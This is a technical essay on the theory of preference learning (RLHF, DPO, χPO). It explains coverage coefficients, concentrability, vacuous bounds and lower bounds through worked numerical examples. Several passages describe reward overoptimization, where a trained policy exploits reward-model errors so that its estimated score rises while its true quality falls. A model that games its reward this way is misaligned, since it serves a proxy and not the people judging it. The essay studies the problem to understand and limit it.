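# Alignment guarantees that depend on constants nobody can compute

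## Preference learning and the form of its guarantees

Preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A person, or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes responses like the marked ones more probable. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and for that reason Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a proxy signal.

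A typical theorem about preference learning bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the best model, given a certain number of comparisons. Most of these bounds contain at least one quantity that nobody can evaluate for a real language model.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), but theorists usually treat the whole response as a single choice. Given a prompt x, the model assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Theorists call such a rule a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The set of responses is finite but "combinatorially large", as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) puts it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of exactly 100 tokens. Training begins from a reference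 policy, π₀, usually a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. This model often also wrote the responses that people compared.

To get from comparisons to quality, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r(x,y), a number that nobody observes, and that an annotator picks response a over response b with probability

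P(a beats b | x) = exp r(x,a) / [exp r(x,a) + exp r(x,b)] = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin flip. A gap of 1 makes the better response win 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 makes it win 95 percent of the time. Only gaps matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

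Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After fine-tuning on demonstrations, developers sample pairs of responses and have people compare them. They then fit a reward model r̂, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by maximizing

Σ log σ( r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser) ),

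which is the log-probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the choices people actually made. Last, they adjust the policy π to maximize

(average of r̂ over responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π₀. The regularization strength β determines how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

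This objective has an exact solution: π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around that. Solving the equation for the reward gives r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x), and since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel. Developers can therefore put the policy straight into the comparison formula and maximize

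Σ log σ( β log[π(winner|x)/π₀(winner|x)] − β log[π(loser|x)/π₀(loser|x)] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents RLHF and DPO as two views of one problem. That is right about the algebra, but the two methods can place quite different requirements on the data.

A reward model, including the implicit one inside DPO, is most accurate on responses like those that people compared. Maximizing its score raises the probability of every high-scoring response, including those that score high only because of the model's errors. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Correcting the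 Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting because it comes from responses that are missing from the dataset, so there is no record of how people would have judged them.

### Where the typical bound comes from

Suppose a reward model has a small average error on responses from the reference policy. How large can its error be on responses from some other policy π? An average over π is the same thing as an average over π₀ in which each response counts π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) times. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to that weighted average gives

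|average error under π| ≤ √C(π) × √(mean squared error under π₀),

where C(π) is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses from π. This is the coverage coefficient. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove essentially this inequality, and describe their version of the coefficient (the square root of C) as an amplification factor: it measures how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves to responses that were rare in the data.

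The mean squared error, for its part, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. It falls roughly as log|Π|/n, where n is the number of comparisons and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose among, since more candidates take more evidence to tell apart. Put the two pieces together and the typical guarantee appears:

shortfall ≲ √( C × log|Π| / n ).

The shortfall is the average true reward of a comparator policy minus that of the trained policy, where the comparator is some good policy used as a yardstick. The sign ≲ hides constant factors, which can be large. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for a variant of DPO, with a leading factor that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. For a range of 5, at which annotators would pick the best response over the worst 99.3 percent of the time, the exponential alone is about 22,000. They regard this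 as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, which is plausible because a nearly unanimous vote gives little information about the size of the reward gap.

The formula does not specify which policy's coverage C measures. Suppose training picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. Its shortfall is then at most the amount by which r̂ underestimates the comparator's reward plus the amount by which r̂ overestimates the trained policy's reward. Coverage of the comparator limits the underestimate. The overestimate depends on coverage of the trained policy, which could be any policy in the class, so the proof has to assume that the data cover all of them. This assumption is called all-policy concentrability. Some methods use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward of responses about which the data contain little information. Pessimism limits the overestimate, so the proof needs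 only single-policy concentrability, which requires the data to cover just the comparator.

The term "concentrability" comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from logged data and cannot try anything new. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the largest (worst-case) ratio, across all policies in a class, of how often a policy reaches a situation to how often that situation appears in the data.

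### One prompt and three responses

The coverage coefficient above is an average, but some theorems instead use the uniform coverage coefficient, the largest value of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all responses and prompts. We can compute both in a small example with one prompt and three possible responses: a short adequate answer, a long adequate answer, and an excellent answer that the reference policy produces once in a thousand tries.

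| Policy | Short | Long | Excellent | Average coverage | Uniform coverage | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always short | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Excellent one time in ten | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 10.8 | 100 | 0.37 |
| Always excellent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 |

For the third policy, the ratios are 0.9, about 0.9 and 100. Weighting them by 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 gives 10.8, nearly all of it from the excellent response. The best policy always gives that response, and both of its coefficients are 1,000. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, which contains 2,000 responses, the excellent response will appear about twice. The reward model can learn about it only from those two appearances, which is what a large C in the numerator means.

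The example also shows how the two kinds of concentrability differ. If the short answer were the best, a single-policy guarantee would have a coefficient of 2, but an all-policy guarantee would still have a coefficient of 1,000 because it covers every policy in the class, including "always excellent".

KL divergence ranks these policies differently. "Excellent one time in ten" is closer to the reference in KL than "always short", yet its uniform coverage is fifty times as large. If the excellent answer becomes a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, uniform coverage for "excellent one time in ten" rises from 100 to 100,000, while its KL divergence rises only from 0.37 to about 1.06. Song and colleagues point out that a bound on KL can allow exponentially large ratios, so they separately assume that the ratios near the reference policy are reasonably small. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm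 for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still makes a similar assumption.

Real responses are much rarer than one in a thousand. If each token has probability one half, an exact text of 200 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and a comparator that always produced that text would have a coverage coefficient of about 10⁶⁰. A sensible comparator would spread its probability over many wordings and have a far smaller coefficient, but nobody has the comparator needed to calculate how much smaller. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on coverage in the related problem of choosing among a model's responses with an imperfect reward model.

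### Which terms have a value

A developer who tried to evaluate the right-hand side would already know the number of comparisons n and the β they chose. But the β that gives the best version of the bound in Huang, Zhan and colleagues depends on the coverage and true reward of the candidate policies, and they say it is unclear how to select this β from data.

Class complexity, log|Π|, can be computed, but the obvious calculation makes the guarantee useless. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so log|Π| is about 89 billion. With a million comparisons and perfect coverage (C = 1), the square root is roughly 300, but if rewards run from 0 to 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1.

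A more careful measure of complexity can tighten these bounds. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the size of the class with the number of bits needed to store one heavily compressed trained model, and obtains informative bounds on next-token prediction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does something similar for tasks where a program can check each answer. In both cases the researchers could measure performance on the training data directly, but comparison data do not allow that for the true reward. Tang and colleagues note that the reward model's mean squared error is "typically not directly observable" from preference labels, which record choices and not rewards. A developer can check how often the reward model agrees with fresh comparisons,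 but that rate is not the mean squared error.

A developer cannot compute the comparator's coverage either, but for a simpler reason. The denominator of the ratio, π₀(y|x), can be computed for any given response. The numerator requires the comparator's own probabilities, which the developer doesn't have because the comparator is the best policy, the one that training is meant to find.

The guarantee also depends on realizability, which does not appear in the formula. This is the assumption that the class Π contains the optimal policy, or that the class of reward models contains the true reward. The two versions are equivalent in the setting of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, by the same kind of algebra that produces DPO. Realizability either holds or fails, and if it fails, the inequality no longer follows. A larger class makes the assumption more plausible but also increases log|Π|. Checking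 the assumption directly would require comparing the members of the class with a reward that nobody has observed.

### Unknown, not estimable and vacuous

The word "unknown" can cover problems with different remedies. A quantity is merely unknown if it has a definite value that nobody has worked out yet. For example, the KL divergence between a newly trained policy and its reference is unknown until someone estimates it by sampling responses from the trained policy.

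A quantity is not estimable if no procedure could recover it reliably from the kind of data available. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise version for prediction error. Under its definition, a class of models is estimable if some procedure, using only the training data and the trained model, comes within a fixed margin of the true error with high probability. The same procedure must do this for every learning algorithm and for every data distribution that the class can fit perfectly. The definition is strict mainly because one procedure must work in every case, so a quantity that is not estimable in this sense can still be easy to estimate in a favorable special case.

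In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the coverage profile, the probability that a model underweights a response from the target distribution by a factor of at least N. They write that it generally cannot be estimated because it depends on the target's unknown probabilities. The exception is distillation, where one model learns from another whose probabilities are available.

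A bound is vacuous when it is so loose that it permits every possible outcome. Gastpar and colleagues apply the word to a bound that implies performance no better than guessing labels at random. In preference learning, the equivalent is a bound that permits a shortfall larger than the whole range of the reward. The bound of 300 above is vacuous even though every number used to calculate it was known or stipulated. A bound that contains a coefficient nobody can estimate might be quite tight, but nobody could know whether it was.

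A developer can ignore the theorem and test the trained model on new prompts. Gastpar and colleagues grant that a validation set always works as a measurement, but they want a bound to come from a theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave across many conditions. The guarantees of preference learning are meant to provide that kind of prediction. For instance, four times as many comparisons should halve the bound, whatever the value of C, provided that C stays the same. The shortfall itself, however, may not shrink at that rate. This leaves open what one may believe about a particular language model on the basis of a theorem whose right-hand side has no known value.

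## What the theorems prove and where the unknown constants enter

Each unknown constant in a preference-learning bound enters at a specific step of the proof. We can see where by working through the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), a variant of DPO designed by Huang, Zhan and colleagues. χPO is close to what developers already use, and its guarantee requires only single-policy concentrability.

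### One changed line in DPO

DPO gives each response a score, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], and adjusts the policy so that winners score higher than losers. χPO adds the ratio itself to the score:

score(x,y) = β { π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) + log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] }.

If training makes a response 100 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, its DPO score rises by 4.6β and its χPO score by about 104β. χPO can therefore account for a strong preference with a modest change in probability, so the policy moves less from the reference. χPO also clips the difference between the two scores in a pair to between −2R and 2R, where the true reward ranges from 0 to R.

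The extra term in the score corresponds to an extra penalty in the objective. DPO comes from maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence, and χPO comes from the same objective with the chi-squared divergence added to the penalty. That divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so χPO penalizes a policy for having a large coverage coefficient. The KL term is still needed because, under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the algebra that converts a policy into an implicit reward fails there. The guarantee holds with an arbitrarily small positive weight on the KL term.

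The KL and chi-squared penalties place very different limits on how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL penalty allows the probability to grow by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. With the chi-squared term, the limit is 1 + R/β = 21, up to a constant factor.

### Step one: small reward error on reference data

Every policy assigns scores, so it contains an implicit reward model r̂. Training with χPO selects the implicit reward model in the class that makes the recorded choices most probable. By a standard result on maximum likelihood, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared distance between the fitted model's predicted choice probabilities and the true ones is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

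Class size matters because a wrong candidate can fit the data better than the true one by luck. For any one candidate, the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so ruling out |Π| of them takes a number of comparisons proportional to log|Π|. The argument also requires realizability, meaning that the class contains the true candidate, because it compares each wrong candidate with the true one. In χPO, the class has to contain the best policy for the β in use, so changing β changes the assumption.

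The result so far concerns choice probabilities, and the theorem is about rewards. Converting one to the other brings in the factor that is exponential in the reward range. When two responses are close in quality, a change in the reward gap shows up clearly in people's choices. To tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 0 at two standard errors, one needs about 19 comparisons of the same pair. Gaps of 5 and 6 give win rates of 99.33 and 99.75 percent, and telling those apart takes about 1,500 comparisons. The proof has to allow for the flattest part of the curve that the clipped scores can reach, and it obtains

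ε² ≲ R² e⁴ᴿ log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where ε² is the average squared error in the estimated reward gap between two responses from the reference policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues regard this exponential as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but part of it may come from the proof. The number of comparisons needed to resolve a gap near R by comparing the same two responses grows roughly as eᴿ, while the theorem's sample size grows as e⁴ᴿ. Annotators can also compare each of two very unequal responses with a third of middling quality, and measuring two gaps of 2.5 takes far fewer comparisons than measuring one gap of 5. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on which pairs annotators see, and a method that chose closely matched pairs could probably avoid much of the exponential factor.

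### Step two: carrying the error to another policy

The error ε describes responses that the reference policy writes, but we need the error on responses from some other policy π. The change-of-measure inequality from the previous section supplies it. Here it applies to gaps, since comparisons reveal rewards only up to a shift for each prompt. One response in each pair comes from π, and the other comes from π₀ and serves as a baseline:

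average error in the gap ≲ (V/R) × √C(π) × ε.

Coverage enters here, once for each policy we care about. The new quantity V is the largest gap in implicit reward that any policy in the class can produce. Developers can measure and limit V, unlike R or C.

One objection to this step is that a limit on V also limits every probability ratio in the class to about V/β, so the proof seems to assume coverage of all policies. Huang, Zhan and colleagues answer that χPO's target policy already satisfies such a limit, so removing the policies that violate it loses nothing. They add that substituting V/β into an ordinary all-policy guarantee would give a weaker result than theirs. The answer seems right, but it depends on the chi-squared penalty. The best KL-regularized policy can have ratios exponential in R/β, so for DPO a comparable limit would either exclude the target policy or be too large to help.

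### Step three: cancelling the trained policy's coverage

Without pessimism, the trained policy π̂ falls short of the comparator π* by at most ε√C(π*) + ε√C(π̂), up to constants. This is the all-policy guarantee from the previous section.

The remaining step uses a property of implicit rewards: every policy is the exact maximizer of the penalized objective under its own implicit reward. The trained policy therefore does at least as well on that objective as the comparator does. Writing the penalty as βC(π) and again leaving out constants, we get

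shortfall ≲ [ ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) ] + [ ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂) ].

The second bracket has an upper limit because the penalty rises faster than the error. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 if the trained policy's coverage coefficient C(π̂) is 25, zero if it is 100, and −90 if it is 10,000. The maximum is ε²/(4β) = 0.25 whatever policy training produces, so the bound does not depend on C(π̂).

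A KL penalty doesn't achieve this. The previous section described a policy that gives the excellent answer one time in ten. In the version where the reference policy gives that answer once in a million tries, the policy's average coverage is about 10,000 and its KL divergence is 1.06. The error term is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, but a KL penalty with the same β subtracts only about 0.01.

Three terms are left: ε√C(π*), βC(π*) and ε²/β. Setting β = ε/√C(π*) makes them all the same size. Restoring the factors from the first two steps gives the theorem:

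shortfall ≲ V e²ᴿ √( C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

A developer who doesn't know the comparator's coverage can't set β this way but still gets a guarantee, with C(π*) in place of its square root. For a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 10,000, that makes the bound 100 times as large. This fallback and the clipping both use R. In their summarization experiments, Huang, Zhan and colleagues set the clipping range by hand, noting that they did not know R.

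The theorem holds for every comparator at once, and the coverage coefficient is known for one of them, the reference policy. The reference policy covers itself perfectly, so C = 1, and the bound limits how much worse the model can be after training than it was at the start. This modest guarantee still depends on realizability, R and the size of the class, but not on an unknown coverage coefficient. A bound on how much training improves the model would again depend on one.

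### Putting numbers into the bound

The previous section computed only the square root, which is about 300 for a model with 8 billion parameters, a million comparisons and perfect coverage. The theorem multiplies that figure by Ve²ᴿ, which is about 15 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and V = 2. The bound on the shortfall is then roughly 4,400, even though the shortfall can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 19 trillion comparisons. This calculation also leaves out a numerical constant in the proof, which is in the tens.

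Training fewer parameters has limited benefit. If a developer freezes the model and trains a small add-on module with a million 16-bit parameters, the bound is still about 49.

So the theorem, evaluated this way, gives no guarantee about any particular model. The number is so large mainly because every setting of the parameters counts as a separate candidate, although huge numbers of settings give nearly identical policies. A more careful measure of complexity, like those in the previous section, could shrink the number without changing the rest of the proof. The role of coverage is also unaffected, because log|Π| is a factor in the bounds for both DPO and χPO and cancels when we compare them.

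A smaller upper bound for one method doesn't show that the method is better, because the larger bound may be loose. Showing that DPO needs more coverage requires a case where it fails, and several papers provide one.

### Coverage of features and of nearby policies

Other theorems measure coverage differently, which sometimes replaces an astronomical coefficient with a small one. The earliest such theorem for preference learning is by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe it as a result for linear models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. By their account, Zhu and his coauthors show that standard methods depend on all-policy coverage, and give a pessimistic algorithm whose error is at most of the order √(poly(C, d)/n), where C is the uniform coverage coefficient of the comparator alone. A sharper version replaces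 C with the coverage of features.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a coefficient of this kind, D². It is the largest ratio of two reward models' squared disagreement on one response to their average squared disagreement on reference data, across all pairs of models in the class and all responses. If D² is small, two models that agree on the data must nearly agree everywhere.

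Suppose a third of the reference policy's answers are plain, a third include only a citation, and a third include only a worked example. About one in a million includes both. A policy that always gives both has a coverage coefficient of a million. But in a linear model, the reward for including both is the sum of the two separate effects, and the data contain plenty of evidence about each effect, so D² is 6.

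That reduction depends entirely on the linear assumption. If readers like a citation and like a worked example but find the combination tedious, the model will overrate the rare answer that has both, and no amount of reference data will reveal the error. Using feature coverage thus weakens the coverage requirement but relies on realizability, here the assumption that the true reward is linear in the features. This trade is awkward for a language model, because the features are learned and nobody has a list of the ones that determine human approval.

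*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes a similar tradeoff. It assumes that preferences come directly from an ideal language model, so that people prefer a response more often when that model gives it a higher probability. It bounds the KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one by a multiple of (C/γ²) × log(|Π|/δ)/n, where γ sets how strongly probability affects preference. The coefficient C compares reward errors under the ideal model with reward errors on the data, and can be finite even where the probability ratio is infinite. The bound shrinks as 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n, but still requires a finite class Π that contains the ideal model.

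In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a 1/√n rate under a weaker condition, which lets the prompts cover only part of the feature space. They assume the true reward of each response is available, so their theorem doesn't cover inferring rewards from comparisons. They also assume that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 4,096 such vectors, but there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token responses.

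Song and colleagues keep probability ratios but ask for them over fewer policies. They define global coverage as a limit on π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for every policy and every response. Local coverage imposes the limit only on policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They prove that under global coverage the shortfall of DPO is at most a multiple of the global coefficient times the root-mean-square reward error on reference data. For RLHF with online sampling, the local coefficient takes its place. (Their bounds contain the coefficient itself where χPO's has a square root, because in their proof both responses in a pair move away from the reference policy.)

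RLHF needs only the weaker requirement because its penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Suppose the reward model's output always lies between −R′ and R′. The reference policy scores at least −R′ on the penalized objective because its KL divergence from itself is zero. The trained policy must score at least as well, and its average reward is at most R′, so its KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R′/β. DPO computes its loss only on the fixed dataset, so the loss does not control the probability of responses missing from that dataset.

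The local coefficient can still be enormous. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the permitted KL divergence is 40. A particular text, like the 200-token one in the previous section, might have probability 10⁻⁶⁰ under the reference policy. A policy that produces this text a quarter of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence of about 34, so it lies inside the ball. Its ratio for that text is 2.5 × 10⁵⁹, whereas the ratios of the exact RLHF solution stay below e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Because the ball includes policies like this one, Song and colleagues have to assume separately that the local coefficient is reasonably small.

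They also conjecture that ordinary RLHF cannot achieve a meaningful guarantee when the data cover only the comparator, because KL is too weak a penalty to produce pessimism.

### Replacing coverage with exploration

All of the bounds so far, except Li and colleagues', concern comparisons collected in advance. If a developer can collect new comparisons during training, the model can produce the responses whose quality is in doubt and people can judge them, so the method can create coverage.

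Xie and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning. They define coverability as the best worst-case coverage that any data distribution could achieve, including one designed with complete knowledge of the problem. If coverability is good, an exploring algorithm can learn efficiently without knowing which distribution achieves it. In the three-response example, the reference policy has a uniform coverage coefficient of 1,000 for the policy "always excellent". A dataset with equal numbers of all three responses would cover every policy with a coefficient of 3, and the amount of data an exploring algorithm needs depends on this smaller coefficient.

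For a language model, the corresponding number could be as large as the number of possible responses, unless the policies in the class concentrate on much the same texts, and nobody knows how much they do. The theorem also assumes observed rewards and a stronger form of realizability than the offline bounds require. Xie and colleagues also show that the existence of data covering the best policy isn't enough for efficient exploration, so single-policy concentrability has no direct counterpart here.

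Zhao and colleagues study preference learning itself. Their algorithm first collects comparisons on responses from the reference policy, fits an intermediate policy, and then collects more on responses from that policy. To come within a shortfall s of the best KL-regularized policy, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to

max( D²/β², 1/(βs) ) × log N,

where N measures the size of the reward-model class. Coverage appears only in the first term, which doesn't depend on the accuracy one wants. In earlier results it typically multiplies a term like 1/s². With D² = 10,000, β = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the maximum is a million, while D²/s² is a hundred million. Once the first stage has paid for coverage, further accuracy costs the same whether coverage was good or bad. A developer who doesn't know D, however, doesn't know when the first stage is long enough.

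Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) do without deliberate exploration in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their online algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, refits its estimate, and uses the new estimate without adjustment. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T. This works because, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best KL-regularized policy never raises or lowers a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β) from its value under the reference policy. Any policy in that range always has some chance of producing every response that matters.

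The same factor e^(1/β) multiplies their bound for general preferences. The factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. They also report an offline guarantee under single-policy coverage, without pessimism. This may be compatible with the conjecture by Song and colleagues, though it seems to contradict it, because a bound can be finite and still contain the exponentially large ratios that concerned Song and colleagues.

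None of these newer results removes the exponential dependence on the reward range. Zhao and colleagues state their main result for a constant reward scale, Wu and colleagues fix the range at 1, and *Beyond RLHF* omits constants that depend only on the range, so a reader who compares only the formulas could easily think the dependence was gone.

### What no method can guarantee

Lower bounds show which parts of the upper bounds are unavoidable. The previous section mentioned the one that Huang, Block and colleagues prove for choosing among a model's responses with an imperfect reward model. Let ε² now be the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses, and take any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible for that reference policy. For any method, there is a true reward, a reward model with that error and a comparator with coverage of at most C such that

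shortfall ≥ ¼ √( C × ε² ).

With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and C = 100, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and extra computation doesn't reduce it.

The square root of coverage in the χPO theorem reflects a real obstacle, which we can see roughly by putting all of the reward model's error on one response. If the reference policy gives that response with probability 1/C, an error of size ε√C there contributes exactly ε² to the mean squared error. In the numerical case, the reward model can be wrong by the entire range of 1 on a response that appears once in a hundred tries and still have a small average error. A method then risks choosing a bad response if it uses the score and missing an excellent one if it doesn't.

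The lower bound shows that every method has a hard instance, which may differ from one method to another. This doesn't imply that any existing language model is such an instance. A real reward model's errors may be spread evenly over common and rare responses, or the model may extrapolate well to responses absent from its training data. The lower bound rules out any guarantee that holds for every reward model with a given average error and improves on this dependence on coverage. A stronger guarantee requires a further assumption about where the errors fall.

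A different impossibility applies when preferences can be circular, so that no reward function explains them. The goal is then a minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct two problems that differ only in people's true preferences. In both, the reference data cover a minimax winner with a uniform coefficient of at most 2, and the learner knows which two preference models could be true. Yet any algorithm, given any number of comparisons, has an average gap of at least 1/8 on their scale on at least one of the problems. A gap of 1/8 means that some rival beats the algorithm's policy about 53 percent of the time.

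This happens because knowing that a policy is unbeaten requires knowing how it does against its rivals, and data that cover only that policy may contain no information about them. Wu and colleagues do obtain a single-policy guarantee for circular preferences, but for a different objective, which applies a KL penalty to both the policy and its rivals for leaving the reference policy. A rival that relies on responses missing from the data therefore incurs a large penalty.

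Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail with only three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. Suppose the ideal policy produces each of the other two half the time, β is 0.1, and DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both. The trained policy then produces each of them with probability 0.452. The remaining probability, about 10 percent, goes to the third response, which makes the KL penalty infinite because the reference policy never produces that response.

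The infinity is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from the penalty rather than the true reward, and a language model normally gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Song and colleagues assume a bounded reward model for RLHF but make no similar assumption for DPO. They acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would ruin RLHF in the same example, and they defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. The example still shows a real gap in DPO, because very small errors on the data can shift a noticeable share of probability to a response that nobody has judged.

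### Four responses and ten comparisons

Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example in which DPO fails on the true reward itself. It has one prompt, four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a common bad response otherwise. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. Its class contains exactly two reward models, one for each possibility.

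With n = 10, the dataset contains 20 responses, and there is a 12 percent chance that neither rare response is among them. In that case, the two reward models fit the data equally well. Suppose training selects the wrong one. DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. With β = 0.2, the safe response gets 0.5 × e^2.5 = 6.09 and the rare bad response gets 0.05 × e⁵ = 7.42. The other two stay at 0.05 and 0.40. Dividing by the total of 13.96 gives the DPO column below. Solving the corresponding equation for χPO, with the same β and reward model, gives the χPO column.

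| Response | True reward | Mistaken reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Average mistaken reward | | | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

DPO puts 53 percent of its probability on a bad response that never appeared in the data. Its estimated reward rises from 0.30 to 0.75 while its true reward falls below that of the reference policy it started from, which is a small example of overoptimization. χPO uses the same wrong estimate for the rare response but still improves on the reference policy, because it heavily penalizes large increases in any response's probability.

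No method could be expected to find the rare good response, because its coverage coefficient is 20 and the data contain nothing about it. The policy that always gives the safe response has a coefficient of 2, so it is the fair comparator, and DPO falls short of it by 0.28.

More data does not solve the problem if the rare responses become rarer at the same rate. With n = 10,000 and β = 1/(2 log n), or about 0.054, DPO still puts about half its probability on the bad response, and more with a smaller β. χPO with β = 0.01 puts about 0.24 percent of its probability on that response.

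In this example, the probabilities of the winning and losing responses both fall during training, as several researchers have observed in real DPO runs. The safe response drops from 0.50 to 0.44 and the common bad one from 0.40 to 0.03, as probability moves to a response outside the dataset. Such a shift can also be a good sign. Song and colleagues describe a linear case in which the model extrapolates correctly and probability moves to the best response, which was also missing from the data.

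A larger β would prevent DPO's failure in the four-response problem. At n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, DPO gives the safe response 98 percent of the time. To rule out this fix, Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a second prompt, on which one response is only slightly better than the rest. A β large enough to prevent the failure on the first prompt then keeps the policy from exploiting the small difference on the second. Across both prompts, DPO's shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/log n for any β, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Going from a hundred comparisons to a million cuts 1/log n by a factor of 3 and 1/√n by a factor of 100.

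A popular fix, which adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to keep good responses probable, fails on the same construction. Earlier papers proved a single-policy guarantee for that combination, but they assumed a convex class of reward models, meaning that the average of any two models in the class is also in it. Neural networks don't generally form such a class, and neither do the two reward models in this example.

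## Why the constants cannot be estimated from samples

A developer cannot reliably estimate a coverage coefficient by drawing many responses and averaging their probability ratios. For the comparator policy, nobody can compute the ratio's numerator. Both probabilities are available for the trained policy, but the average still tends to be far too low.

### Probabilities that nobody has

Chen and colleagues write that neither the KL divergence nor the coverage profile can be estimated in general. For instance, when people wrote the target text, we have samples from the target distribution but don't know their probabilities.

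A developer can at least put an upper limit on the KL divergence by computing the cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the data, which requires only the model's own probabilities. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the data are. If a model's cross-entropy on 200-token responses is 300 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural), its KL divergence is between 0 and 300. When we compare two models on the same data, the unknown entropy cancels, so we can estimate the difference between their KL divergences without knowing either one, but there is no similar cancellation for the coverage profile.

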